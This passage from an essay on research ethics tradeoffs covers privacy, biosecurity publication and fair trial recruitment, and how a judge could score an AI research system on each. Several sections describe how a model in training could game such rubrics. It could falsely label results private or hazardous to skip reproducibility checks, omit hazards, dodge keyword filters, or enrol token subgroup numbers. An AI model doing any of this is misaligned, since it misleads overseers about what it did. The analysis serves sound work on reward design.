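Researchers can also publish synthetic data, artificial records that imitate the statistical patterns of the real ones. Anyone can then check whether the published code runs on these records. UK Biobank lets researchers publish synthetic records only if they generate them from published summary statistics or from simulations that need no individual data. It forbids methods such as shuffling the ID numbers of real participants.

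The rule protects participants, but it limits what the artificial records can reproduce. Suppose the published summaries give the patients' age distribution and the share who have diabetes, but not how the two are related. Records generated from these summaries will match both but show no link between age and diabetes. Code that looks for a link will run correctly but find nothing, even if the original study found a strong link.

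A generator trained on the real records could capture the link, but it might also copy some real patients. The oversight committee has a similar worry about AI models in general, that a user may be able to prompt a model trained on participants' records into reproducing them. Synthetic data can show that code works, but they can't confirm a finding unless the generator captured the pattern behind it.

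### Differential privacy

Cynthia Dwork and other computer scientists introduced differential privacy in 2006 as a mathematical limit on what published results can reveal about any one person. Let M be a procedure that computes a result and adds random noise to it. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them includes one extra person. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair, in either order, and every set S of possible results,

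Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S]

Under ε-differential privacy, adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy but requires more noise.

If ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so an attacker who thought beforehand that there was a 50% chance that a certain woman was in the study can become at most about 62% sure after seeing the published result. To publish a count with this guarantee, a hospital can add noise from a Laplace distribution centered at zero, with a standard deviation of about 2.8. An error of that size is trivial if 12,000 patients had a side effect, but if only 12 had it, the published count could easily be 9 or 15.

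Repeated releases also weaken the guarantee. Under the basic composition rule, the ε values add up, so twenty counts at 0.5 each have a combined ε of 10. Since e^10 is about 22,000, this guarantees very little privacy. A researcher who wants to publish many results from a small group of patients must accept either very noisy results or weak privacy.

The method also conflicts with reproducibility more directly. A second run on the same records draws new noise and gives a different answer. Publishing the seed, as good practice normally requires, would make the answer repeatable, but a reader could then calculate the noise and subtract it. Outsiders can still rerun later steps exactly on the noisy figures, but they can't recover the result the original records would have given. UK Biobank's committee recommends further research on differential privacy, along with other ways to reduce the risk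 of re-identification.

### What a judge can verify

A judge that reads only a research plan can check any commitments about where the records will stay, who may use them, whether outsiders can send in code, and what value of ε applies. It can also spot contradictions, such as promising both to keep the data anonymous and to publish raw motion data. It can't tell whether the AI system will keep these promises. It also can't tell how many records in the dataset are unique, because that requires counting them.

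A criterion that only asks for de-identified data is close to boilerplate, since the file on 413,000 UK Biobank participants would have met it. A better criterion would require the system to report the smallest number of people who share any combination of the attributes it plans to publish. Someone with access to the records could check the figure, and a result of 1 would show that at least one person has a combination nobody else in the data shares.

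A repository gives the judge more evidence. UK Biobank's daily search starts with a fast scan of every version of every file for patterns such as participant ID numbers. AI agents then read the documentation, work out what the project does, and examine spreadsheets, notebooks and images to decide whether real data are exposed. People validate the findings. A judge with similar tools could also test the code on synthetic data and check that the authors listed their settings.

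This kind of evidence is much better at proving a violation than at ruling one out. One patient's record in a repository is enough to prove a violation, but even if the repository is clean, there could be a copy on somebody's laptop or a reasoning trace that quotes patients' records. In April 2026, UK Biobank already had systems for detecting exposed data, but none of them detected the Xianyu listings before the anonymous email arrived.

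A judge without access to the patient records can see that the code runs, but can't confirm that it produced the published numbers. If the rubric excuses studies of private data from the reproducibility criterion, a model in training could choose private data, say that it can't share them, and report results that it never computed. To prevent this, the operator of the secure environment could log which version of the code ran, on which dataset, and what results it produced. The judge could then compare the log with the published code and results without seeing any patient's record.

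## Publication against biosecurity

Dual-use research is research that people could use to help or to harm. For example, a study of how a virus spreads might help doctors stop an outbreak or help someone start one. In a 2011 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that could cause harm directly or enable someone to cause it.

Both terms are very broad, since almost any knowledge has some harmful use. A paper from the research institute RAND, *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra et al., 2025), therefore concentrates on information that someone could misuse with little or no modification, and that could seriously threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. The US government used nearly the same test in 2024 to define "dual-use research of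 concern".

### How this conflict differs from the privacy one

In the hospital study, researchers could publish their code and restrict access to the records. That compromise fails when the method itself is dangerous, because other scientists need the method to repeat the work.

The harm also falls on different people. A leak of hospital records harms the patients in the dataset, whom the hospital can identify, while a misused pathogen study could harm anyone in the world, and nobody can ask everyone for consent. Such a disaster is much less likely than a privacy breach, but it would be far larger and is harder to predict. A hospital can count how many of its records are unique, but nobody has enough past cases to estimate the chance that a published method will lead to a pandemic.

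No one can undo publication either. Leaked health records are also hard to retrieve, but each copy that UK Biobank removes reduces the number of people who can look up a neighbour. With a hazardous method, one capable reader is enough to cause harm. Atanda and colleagues give the example of al-Qaeda's deputy leader, who started an anthrax programme after studying Western biomedical publications. The attack he planned never took place, so the case shows that some readers intend harm, but also that reading alone doesn't enable them to carry it out.

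### The H5N1 papers

The best-known dispute concerns H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but by 2011 had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. That year, Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in the United States separately made versions of the virus that could spread between mammals. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review them.

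In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let a reader repeat the experiments. The recommendation was not binding. The board also wanted the government to find a way to give the details to scientists who needed them. The following month, leading flu researchers announced a voluntary pause in such experiments, which lasted about a year.

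Supporters of withholding the methods argued that very few readers needed them and that the worst outcome of publishing them was a pandemic. They also feared that a laboratory with poor safety standards might try to repeat the work and have an accident. Supporters of publication replied that people who monitor bird flu needed to know which changes in the virus to look for. They added that it was too late for secrecy, since Fouchier had already presented his results at a conference and reviewers had copies of the papers.

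In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay, partly because nobody had a workable system for deciding who should receive the details. In March the board examined revised versions and changed its position, voting unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support full publication of Fouchier's. The majority thought that the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse and that the findings could improve surveillance. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

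The board presumably cared about safety and openness as much in March as in December, but its estimate of the risks and benefits had changed, and so had its options. In December it had hoped for managed access, but by March the realistic choice was between publishing everything and publishing almost nothing useful. The board reviewed the work only after the experiments were finished and many people already knew the results. Later US policies have tried to identify such research earlier.

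### What journals and preprint servers check

In 2003, well before the H5N1 papers, editors of leading journals, including *Science* and *Nature*, agreed to weigh the benefit of publishing a paper against the risk. They said in a joint statement that if the potential harm outweighed the benefit to society, the authors should modify the paper or the journal should not publish it.

Publishers and editors compared their practices on 30 September 2025, at a meeting described in WHO's *Governance of dual-use research*. They discussed asking authors to declare possible misuse, consulting experts, and escalating difficult cases. They also discussed the weaknesses of these methods, which are that definitions of dual-use research differ and that authors can avoid a strict journal by publishing elsewhere.

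Preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review, are an obvious alternative. For *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected 52,713 preprints posted in 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, the main server for biology. A program searched the titles and abstracts for the names of dangerous agents and other terms from official control lists, and 2,361 papers matched. The language model GPT-4.1 then read the titles and abstracts of the 1,000 most recent of those.

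The model scored each paper from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine covered dual-use research of concern, three covered pathogens that could cause pandemics, and five covered excessive technical detail. It did this three times with the criteria in different orders, and Sharma and colleagues flagged the 232 of the 1,000 papers that averaged at least 3 on any criterion. If the other 1,361 papers were similar, they would have flagged about 550 in total, or 1% of all the preprints.

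A paper can be flagged without being dangerous, because a score of 3 requires only clear contextual evidence, such as a type of experiment that implies a concern the abstract never mentions. Sharma and colleagues did not compare the scores with experts' judgements, so they have no error rates. They scored 500 random bioRxiv papers that the keyword search had excluded and 500 papers from a server that mostly covers other sciences, and both groups averaged close to zero. This shows that the models can recognise irrelevant papers, but not that they can separate a hazardous virus paper from a harmless one.

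The scores were also unstable. Sharma and colleagues measured agreement among the three runs with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The usual minimum for tentative conclusions is 0.67, and GPT-4.1 reached it on only 8 of the 17 criteria. Two of the criteria for hazardous technical detail had the lowest values, 0.33 and 0.40. A second language model gave the keyword-selected papers an average score of 0.19, compared with 1.16 from GPT-4.1.

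A judge with these weaknesses would cause problems in training. Suppose one research plan in a thousand is hazardous, and the judge always catches it but flags 2% of the harmless plans. Out of a thousand plans, it would flag about 21, and 20 of those would be harmless. A penalty for flagged plans would mostly teach the model to avoid whatever triggers the flag, such as the name of a pathogen. A keyword filter makes this easy because it misses any hazard the model describes in other words.

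Author declarations can be just as weak. Between 2017 and 2019, several journals tried a reporting checklist in which authors described any dual-use oversight in a free-text box. According to Sharma and colleagues, the checklist did not record how anyone had assessed the risks, so boilerplate would satisfy it as a rubric item.

### The US rules of 2026

The US government now tries to stop the most dangerous research before there is anything to publish. On 20 July, the White House science office approved a policy that replaces the 2024 rules on dual-use research and ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a page from ASPR, the federal health preparedness agency. Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) summarises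 this as work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as helping it spread or undermining vaccines.

Funding agencies must also set up a government board to review doubtful proposals, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The government planned to implement the policy in mid-November.

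Earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the new policy is based instead on the potential consequences of the research. This standard can cover dangers that nobody has listed, but a list is easier to apply because it doesn't require researchers to predict what their experiments will produce.

Even some supporters of tighter controls think the wording is too vague. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter rules, said in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) that ways of implementing the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". The biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall thinks the policy is meant to discourage all infectious disease research. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the government should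 pay for safe facilities and training instead of prohibiting research that helps detect, prevent and treat disease.

Some of the affected research seems unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A Chinese account of the dispute, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 will stay suspended. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Researchers who break the rules may lose their federal funding and be barred from new life-science grants for up to five years. When penalties are this severe and the rules this unclear, a cautious researcher will also avoid permitted work. A reward that heavily penalizes violations of a vague criterion could similarly teach a model to avoid infectious disease altogether.

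The White House's policy on high-risk life sciences research is less strict about research done on computers. It creates a group to monitor AI in biology but doesn't prohibit the use of AI in hazardous projects, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). A developer therefore can't rely on the policy alone to decide what an AI research system may do.

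### Biosecurity Data Levels

In February, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) made a more precise proposal in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*. They criticise earlier rules for asking scientists whether a dangerous result was "reasonably anticipated", and want objective categories that treat similar cases alike. They sort biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what an AI model could learn from it.

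| Level | What an AI model could learn | Who could use the data |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing in the categories below; this covers the vast majority of biological data | Anyone |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Users with managed access, whose activity the provider logs |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as which species a virus can infect, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Users whose identity the provider has verified |
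| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause illness, and evade immunity or treatment | Users with approval for a particular purpose, in a secure environment |
| BDL-4 | What makes some variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than natural ones | Users who have passed advance screening, in a secure environment with further checks |

The secure environments resemble those for health records, except that staff also check outgoing material for dangerous content. The restrictions would apply only to newly created data, and Bloomfield and colleagues propose lifting them for any pathogen causing a major outbreak, because fast sharing can then save many lives.

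There is some evidence that controlling data limits what models can do. When the developers of two biological AI models left certain viral data out of training, the models performed worse on tasks involving those viruses. The higher levels also depend on the assumption that models need laboratory measurements of what viruses do and can't learn enough from genetic sequences alone. Some models already predict aspects of viral behaviour from sequences, and Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to revise the levels if these predictions became good enough.

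*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) recommends similar controls for the models themselves, with tiered access to those that someone could misuse to engineer dangerous pathogens.

Such levels are useful for a reward signal because a judge can look up the type of data in a table and check whether the plan includes the matching controls. The judge doesn't have to estimate the chance of a pandemic, because the people who wrote the table have already done so.

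### RAND's framework for disclosure

Findings are harder to classify than data because their danger depends on what the research finds. Atanda and colleagues therefore ask researchers to assess the hazard repeatedly. The lead researcher completes a ten-question form with the proposal and a longer form within eight weeks of starting or by the project's midpoint, whichever comes first, then repeats both before publication. The forms cover benefits as well as risks, and managers make the decision, with independent experts if necessary.

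The longer form produces two scores from 1 to 5, one for the likelihood of misuse and one for its consequences. A five-by-five grid converts each pair of scores into one of four outcomes:

- low risk: proceed without restrictions;
- intermediate risk: do the research, but publish it without hazardous details such as the methods;
- high risk: do the research, but share the results only with selected people who need them;
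- critical risk: do not do the research.

For example, a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2 fall in the intermediate group. The grid is only a starting point, because managers also consider the written answers and the expected benefits.

Atanda and colleagues warn that the grid works worst for unlikely catastrophes. A 0.01% chance of misuse and a 1% chance both get the lowest likelihood score, although the expected harm of the second is a hundred times greater. They suggest calculating expected values directly in such cases.

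### The expected-value argument for withholding

The argument for withholding is that a tiny chance of an enormous harm can outweigh a likely but modest benefit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pandemic would kill 10 million people and that publishing a method in full has a 0.1% chance of helping scientists prevent a natural pandemic of this size. Publishing would then save 10,000 lives on average. If there is also a probability p that someone uses the method to cause such a pandemic, the expected loss is p × 10 million lives, so publishing does more good than harm only if p is below 0.1%.

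If p is 0.01%, the expected loss is 1,000 lives and publishing is better by 9,000 lives. If p is 1%, the expected loss is 100,000 lives and withholding is better by 90,000 lives. A hundredfold uncertainty in p is therefore enough to reverse the answer, and experts could easily disagree by that much about an event with no precedent.

Uncertainty does not make the two options equal, however. Someone who thinks both values of p are equally likely should use their average, 0.505%, which gives an expected loss of 50,500 lives. Most of that loss comes from the higher estimate, so publishing is the better choice only for someone at least 91% sure that the lower estimate is right.

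Managed access, in which only vetted scientists receive the method, changes the comparison. Suppose it keeps 80% of the benefit and cuts the probability of misuse by 90%. The table gives the expected number of lives each option saves compared with telling nobody.

| Option | p = 0.01% | p = 1% | Both equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish in full | +9,000 | −90,000 | −40,500 |
| Share with vetted scientists | +7,900 | −2,000 | +2,950 |
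| Tell nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sharing with vetted scientists is never far from the best option, which is a good reason to prefer it when nobody knows p. But it requires a working vetting system, which did not exist in 2012.

The argument's main weakness is that the benefit is also unknown. The microbiologists who oppose the US rules believe this research could prevent pandemics, but the chance that a particular paper will do so is as hard to estimate as the chance of misuse. If the 0.1% is also uncertain by a factor of a hundred, the ratio of harm to benefit is uncertain by a factor of ten thousand. Anyone can justify withholding almost anything by considering only the possible catastrophe, or publishing it by considering only the benefits.

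If a criterion covers only whether a plan creates an information hazard, the judge would answer "yes" at 0.01% and at 1%, and the reward would fall by the same amount either way.

### Defenders, rediscovery and the costs of secrecy

A recent case from cryptography tests the common objections to withholding. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026), released on 5 December, reports that researchers testing unreleased AI models found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government before making the announcement. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. They say that the public faces no immediate threat and that newer "post-quantum" standards are unaffected.

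Details of attacks were not always withheld. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described two other attacks in detail, neither of which affected any system in use.

Defenders need information too, but not always the hazardous part. A website's owner has to know which encryption to replace, but not how to break it. Even this information came out unevenly. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing. He called the problem urgent and told people to assume that it affected two widely used families of encryption, but said he could not yet give all the details. In biology, the warning may be harder to separate from the method. The people monitoring bird flu wanted to know exactly which changes to look for, and the same details could have helped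 an attacker.

Another objection is that someone else will soon make the same discovery. This is a serious possibility, since the two companies found their weaknesses separately, as the two H5N1 teams had done, but it doesn't necessarily favour publication. If there is a 90% chance that another scientist will soon publish the method anyway, withholding it prevents only a tenth of the harm and loses only a tenth of the benefit. Every figure in the table shrinks to a tenth, so the ranking stays the same.

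The ranking can change if the second discoverer is hostile and keeps the method secret, because the attacker then has a method that the defenders lack. Anthropic and OpenAI note that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research, and conclude that everyone should replace the vulnerable systems quickly. They have brought their own deadline forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. Withholding makes most sense when it gives people time to complete a repair like this. In biology the equivalent might be a vaccine, which could take much longer to develop and distribute.

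Secrecy also has drawbacks. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December, US agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", while the National Security Agency told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to new encryption. Both statements could be true, but outsiders could not judge how worried to be. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled financial markets.

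Restricted access can also be slow and unfair. Bloomfield and colleagues report that committees controlling access to genetic data at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide, and that scientists have complained of arbitrary refusals. Bloomfield and colleagues want guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal.

Finally, secrecy makes errors harder to find. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone can verify a complete, practical attack by running the code to see whether it recovers secret keys. The public can't do this with the withheld findings, although Tsai also cites a report that British officials have confirmed the discovery.

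An AI research system would need a similar outside check. As with private data, if hazardous results were exempt from the reproducibility criterion, a model in training could report findings it never obtained by falsely labelling them hazardous. If disclosing a hazard lowered the model's score, the model could leave it out. RAND's forms have the same weakness, because a researcher who answers "no" to the first question skips the rest unless a manager objects. The developer should therefore have someone other than the model decide whether a result is hazardous, and have a vetted reviewer rerun whatever the model withholds. The reviewer may also need to see the reasoning trace, since it can contain the same hazardous details as the result.

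## Fair selection of research subjects against efficiency

Some people cost much less to study than others, so a researcher with a fixed budget gets the most data by recruiting them. In the past these were often people who could hardly refuse, such as prisoners and poor patients on hospital wards. Now they are more likely to live near a research hospital, be able to take time off work and have only one illness. As a result, many trials leave out other patients who will later need the drug. Fair selection rules out both practices, which often makes a study smaller, slower or more expensive.

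### From protection to inclusion

*The Belmont Report* bases fair selection on its principle of justice. It cites the Tuskegee study, in which US government researchers observed untreated syphilis in poor Black men in rural Alabama and withheld treatment after penicillin became available. Syphilis also affected other groups, so there was no scientific reason to study only these men. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* recounts the commission's fear that researchers would keep choosing minorities, the poor, the very sick and people in institutions because they were readily available. The commission also objected that poor ward patients had once borne most of the burdens of research while private patients got most of the benefits.

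The Common Rule, which governs most federally funded research on people in the United States, requires an ethics board to find that the selection of participants is equitable. The board must consider the study's purpose and setting and pay particular attention to groups such as children, prisoners and disadvantaged people, according to the text on the University of Utah IRB website. The rule doesn't define "equitable", so institutions write their own requirements. *Equitable Subject Selection* (2025), from the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences, requires selection to rest on scientific necessity, "not convenience or vulnerability".

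International codes now also treat exclusion as a possible harm. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) revised its *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-related Research Involving Humans* in 2016. The guidelines bar researchers from choosing a group because poverty or ease of manipulation makes its members easy to recruit, but also require them to justify excluding a group that needs special protection.

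The 2024 revision of the Declaration of Helsinki gives more weight to vulnerability and to how benefits, risks and burdens are distributed, according to the World Medical Association's *Revised Declaration of Helsinki adopted by the global medical community*. Researchers may study a vulnerable group only if the research responds to the group's health needs and the group stands to benefit from the results. They must also show either that the research could not be done with a less vulnerable group or that excluding the vulnerable group would worsen its disadvantages. Under-represented groups should have appropriate access to research.

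### Exploitation, access and results that hold for everyone

These codes demand that researchers not exploit people who are easy to recruit, that people have a fair chance to join a trial that might help them, and that the results hold for everyone who will use the treatment. MacKay and Saylor's *Four Faces of Fair Subject Selection* calls these fair burden sharing, fair opportunity and fair inclusion, and adds a fourth demand, that risks to people outside the study be fairly distributed. For example, the designers of a Zika vaccine study proposed leaving out healthy men because men were more likely than women to infect their sexual partners.

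The demands can conflict. Nobody had studied thalidomide in pregnant women when it caused severe birth defects. *Fair inclusion of pregnant women in clinical trials* describes how this and similar tragedies made people unwilling to test medicines on pregnant women at all, so doctors know even less about which medicines are safe in pregnancy. Excluding these women from a trial protects them from its risks, but it also denies them access to the trial and leaves them to take drugs that nobody has tested in pregnancy.

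In MacKay and Saylor's order of priority, the first rule is that nobody may face an unacceptably high risk, even with consent, just as people may donate their blood but not their hearts. Protecting outsiders comes second. Fair inclusion comes third, ahead of fair opportunity, so a trial can turn away volunteers from one group to make room for another. They argue that nobody has a right to join a particular study, and that knowledge about a neglected group could improve the health of many people.

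MacKay and Saylor would also let disadvantaged adults volunteer for burdensome research. A blood service would not turn away donors for being poorer than average, although it would be fairer if richer people gave more. But recruiters should advertise widely and not target the disadvantaged without a good reason. MacKay and Saylor don't extend this argument to children, who cannot consent for themselves.

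The order depends on judging some purposes more valuable than others, and Tomlinson accused Beauchamp and Childress of merely asserting judgements of this kind. The order is still much more precise than a single criterion called "fair selection". *Ethno-racial categorisations for biomedical studies* (2024) observes that many papers and guidelines never explain what makes a selection fair or how to define the groups. A judge given only the word "fair" could approve a plan because it protects prisoners, without noticing that the study provides no evidence about women.

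### A recruitment budget

Suppose a study has a budget of 100,000 to measure how much a drug lowers blood pressure. A participant from group 1 costs 100, and one from group 2 costs 400 because people in that group live further away and many need an interpreter. If we measure the effect in standard deviations, a study with n participants has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in its average) of 1/√n.

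Recruiting only group 1 gives 1,000 people and a standard error of 0.032. Recruiting equal numbers gives 200 people from each group and an overall standard error of 0.05. If the true effect is 0.1 in both groups, the first plan has an 89% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, and the second has a 52% chance. But only the second plan measures the average effect in group 2, with a standard error of 0.071.

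Selecting for "statistical power per unit of cost" leads to the first plan. It also rules out every mixture of the two groups, because each person from group 2 costs as much as four from group 1. If group 2 consisted of prisoners who cost only 25 each, the same criterion would fill the study with prisoners, so whether it leads to exclusion or exploitation depends on which group costs less.

The first plan gives a precise estimate only for group 1. Suppose that half the drug's future users belong to group 2, and that the drug has an effect of 0.2 in group 1 and none in group 2. The average effect for all users is 0.1, but the estimate from the first plan will be about 0.2. That estimate is wrong by three times its standard error, and no one could detect the error from the data.

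If the effects in the two groups differ by d, studying only group 1 puts the estimate off by d/2. The two plans then have the same typical error when

0.032² + (d/2)² = 0.05²

which gives d ≈ 0.08. Below that, the group 1 plan estimates the average for all users more accurately, and above it the equal plan does. Nobody can find out which case applies without studying group 2.

A developer could instead reward precision about the average for all future users. The best plan would then be to recruit about two people from group 1 for every one from group 2, which would give a standard error of 0.047. Including group 2 is therefore more efficient once the criterion specifies whom the result must describe.

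### How unrepresentative trials are

In the trials supporting the new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 2020, about 8% of participants were Black and 11% were Hispanic, compared with roughly 13% and 19% of the US population. IntuitionLabs' *Clinical Trial Diversity Statistics 2026 by Race & Age* (2026) finds representation still "far from proportional". It also notes that these figures include trials in other countries, so they can't show how fairly American hospitals recruit.

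Some trials also exclude people because of their age or other illnesses. MacKay and Saylor cite heart failure trials with arbitrary upper age limits, although the disease mainly affects older people. In AJMC's *Why Cutting Trial Red Tape Won't Fix Clinical Trial Design* (2026), Francisco Beca, a former drug developer, says the widest gap concerns patients with several diseases. Trials often exclude these patients to get a clear result, but doctors treat them every day.

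An AI system that works with existing records selects research subjects when it chooses a dataset. UK Biobank invited about 9 million people, and the 5.5% who joined were healthier than the general population and less likely to live in poor areas. A model rewarded for large samples at low cost will tend to choose datasets like this one.

Narrow samples have sometimes led to serious errors. Pulse oximeters estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. A U.S. House of Representatives (2026) resolution cites studies in which the devices overestimated oxygen more in Black patients than in White ones, and attributes this to the use of people with lighter skin as the default. In a 2020 study, when the device read 92 to 96%, the true level was below 88% in about 12% of measurements from Black patients and 4% of those from White patients.

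Genetic tests have had a similar problem. In 2016, researchers reported that laboratories had told several patients of African ancestry that they carried variants causing a dangerous heart condition. The variants were harmless and common among Black Americans, but the original studies missed this because their comparison groups included few or no Black people. The researchers calculated that including even a small number would probably have prevented the mistakes.

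These cases show that a result's failure to hold across groups can go unnoticed for years because the people who could have revealed the problem were not in the study. They are not evidence that most results fail to hold across groups.

### What broader recruitment costs

Evidence on costs is thinner, and the fourfold difference in the example is invented. Citeline's *US FDA Drug Center ‘Snapshots’ Show Progress* reports that Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, called for much larger trials to study effects in particular groups. A simple calculation supports him. With 200 people in each group, the difference between the groups has a standard error of 0.1, so the study would usually miss a difference smaller than about 0.2.

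Some changes make selection fairer with little loss of efficiency. If a trial drops exclusions that lack a good reason, more patients qualify and recruitment can become faster. For example, cancer trials have often excluded people with HIV, which many patients now manage well. RAPS's *FDA finalizes three guidances to broaden cancer clinical trial eligibility* describes advice on relaxing other common limits, such as those on laboratory values and time since a patient's last treatment.

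Better searching for participants also helps. DIA Global Forum's *New Balance Between Scientific and Commercial Practicalities for Diverse Clinical Trials* gives an example in which alerts based on patients' health data found 64% of the participants across 25 sites and saved two months. This is one success chosen by an industry publication, so it is weak evidence of typical savings.

Part of the extra cost may not be new. Oyepeju Abioye, a doctor who studies how readable trial documents are, told AJMC that trials should cover travel, lodging and lost wages. Doing so makes group 2 look more expensive, but without reimbursement, participants pay these costs themselves or stay away.

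### US rules on trial diversity in 2026

A 1993 law requires trials funded by the National Institutes of Health to include women and minorities in a way that allows a valid analysis of whether they respond differently. Congress passed further laws on representation in 1997, 2012, 2017 and 2022, according to FDA Law Blog's *Clinical Research Representation* (2025). The 2022 law requires companies to submit a Diversity Action Plan for certain trials of drugs and medical devices.

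That requirement has not yet taken effect. As Goodwin (2024) explains, it covers only studies that start enrolling more than 180 days after the FDA publishes final guidance. In its June 2024 draft, the FDA asked companies for enrolment goals, the reasons for them and the steps they would take to meet them. The final version was due in June 2025, but the FDA missed the deadline.

The FDA removed its draft *Diversity Action Plans to Improve Enrollment of Participants from Underrepresented Populations* (2024) from its website days after President Trump signed an order against diversity programmes in January 2025. A court ordered agencies to restore pages they had taken down. In August 2026, the document was online again, still marked as a draft and not for implementation, with a notice in which the administration rejects what it calls gender ideology.

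Meanwhile, the FDA has pursued some of the same aims in guidance that never mentions diversity. King & Spalding's *FDA Issues New Guidance for Enhancing Participation in Drug Clinical Trials* (2025) describes this December 2025 guidance, which doesn't require action plans but does advise companies to enrol people who match the drug's likely users in age, sex, race and ethnicity, and not to exclude elderly or very sick patients automatically. The guidance doesn't explain how to tell a real difference between groups from chance. This is a serious gap, since a study that tests 20 groups with no real differences will find, on average, one "significant" difference at the 5% level.

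House Republicans have also asked the FDA to keep implementing the 2022 law. Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Riders on the Storm Part 1* that the request is in a committee report, which agencies usually follow but is not legally binding. Some companies still submit plans voluntarily. A developer who wants a fairness criterion therefore has no settled American standard to copy.

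### The case for efficiency

Slow trials harm patients too. If a new treatment would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, six more months of recruitment would mean about 500 more deaths, including some in the groups the delay was meant to help. Citeline's *Cavazzoni Appeals For Pragmatic Approach To Clinic Trial Diversity Plans* reports that the head of the FDA's drug centre wanted to balance diversity against getting treatments to patients as soon as possible. In September 2020, Moderna slowed enrolment in its Covid-19 vaccine trial to recruit more volunteers from minority groups, and people from these groups eventually made up over a third of its roughly 30,000 participants.

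The philosophical case for efficiency is that researchers should minimise total risk to participants and maximise total benefit to everyone. MacKay (2016), in *Fair subject selection in clinical research*, rejects this view because it would exclude people more susceptible to harm, and argues for equality of opportunity. But in their joint paper, MacKay and Saylor would still exclude people whose risk is unacceptably high, and would limit opportunity when a study needs to learn about a neglected group. Total benefit therefore still matters, though it can't justify every sacrifice.

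A narrow sample can also be the right one scientifically. Suppose a cancer drug works only in the quarter of patients whose tumours have a certain mutation, with an effect of 0.4. The average effect across all patients is then 0.1. Because the number of participants needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, a trial open to everyone would need about 16 times as many people as one limited to patients with the mutation, and most of those given the drug couldn't benefit from it. Researchers call limiting a trial in this way "enrichment". The FDA advises them to consider adding a broader group for a secondary analysis, which would test whether the drug fails in the other patients.

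Speed and representation may become easier to combine. Beca expects computer simulations to predict how a drug will work in different populations before a trial begins. He works for a company that specialises in them. The simulations will help only if their data cover the people whom trials leave out, because a model built on data from one group can't reliably predict how another group differs.

A judge should therefore accept a narrow sample only after checking that there is a good scientific reason for it. Without that check, a model in training could label any cheap sample "enriched" or write that another study will cover the missing group. MacKay and Saylor allow funders to achieve fair inclusion across several studies, but a judge who sees one plan at a time can't tell whether the other studies exist.

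### Enrolling too few people to learn anything

Suppose the rubric requires only that the blood pressure study include some people from group 2. The model could recruit 10 of them for 4,000 and spend the rest on 960 people from group 1. The overall standard error would still be 0.032, but for group 2 it would be 0.32. Even if the drug lowered blood pressure by 0.2 standard deviations in that group, the study could easily find an increase.

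Recruiting each group in proportion to its share of the population doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If group 2 made up a tenth of the population, proportional recruitment would give 77 people from it and a standard error of 0.11, larger than the effect the study is meant to detect. Pink Sheet's *Diversity Enrichment* reports that the FDA thought more than proportional enrolment might be justified for some groups, although the agency did not intend to run statistical tests on them.

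The number of people needed depends on the question. A few dozen may show that a genetic variant is common in a group, as in the heart condition case, but measuring a small drug effect takes hundreds. A better criterion would set a maximum standard error for each group, and the judge could use the planned numbers to check whether a study meets it. A later check would have to use the numbers enrolled, since companies don't always carry out their plans. DIA Global Forum describes a significant gap between the action plans the FDA has disclosed and current late-stage trials.

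The hospital rubric gives fair selection and statistical power 3 points each. Suppose the power criterion requires at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1, and the strict version of the fairness criterion requires a standard error of at most 0.1 for group 2.

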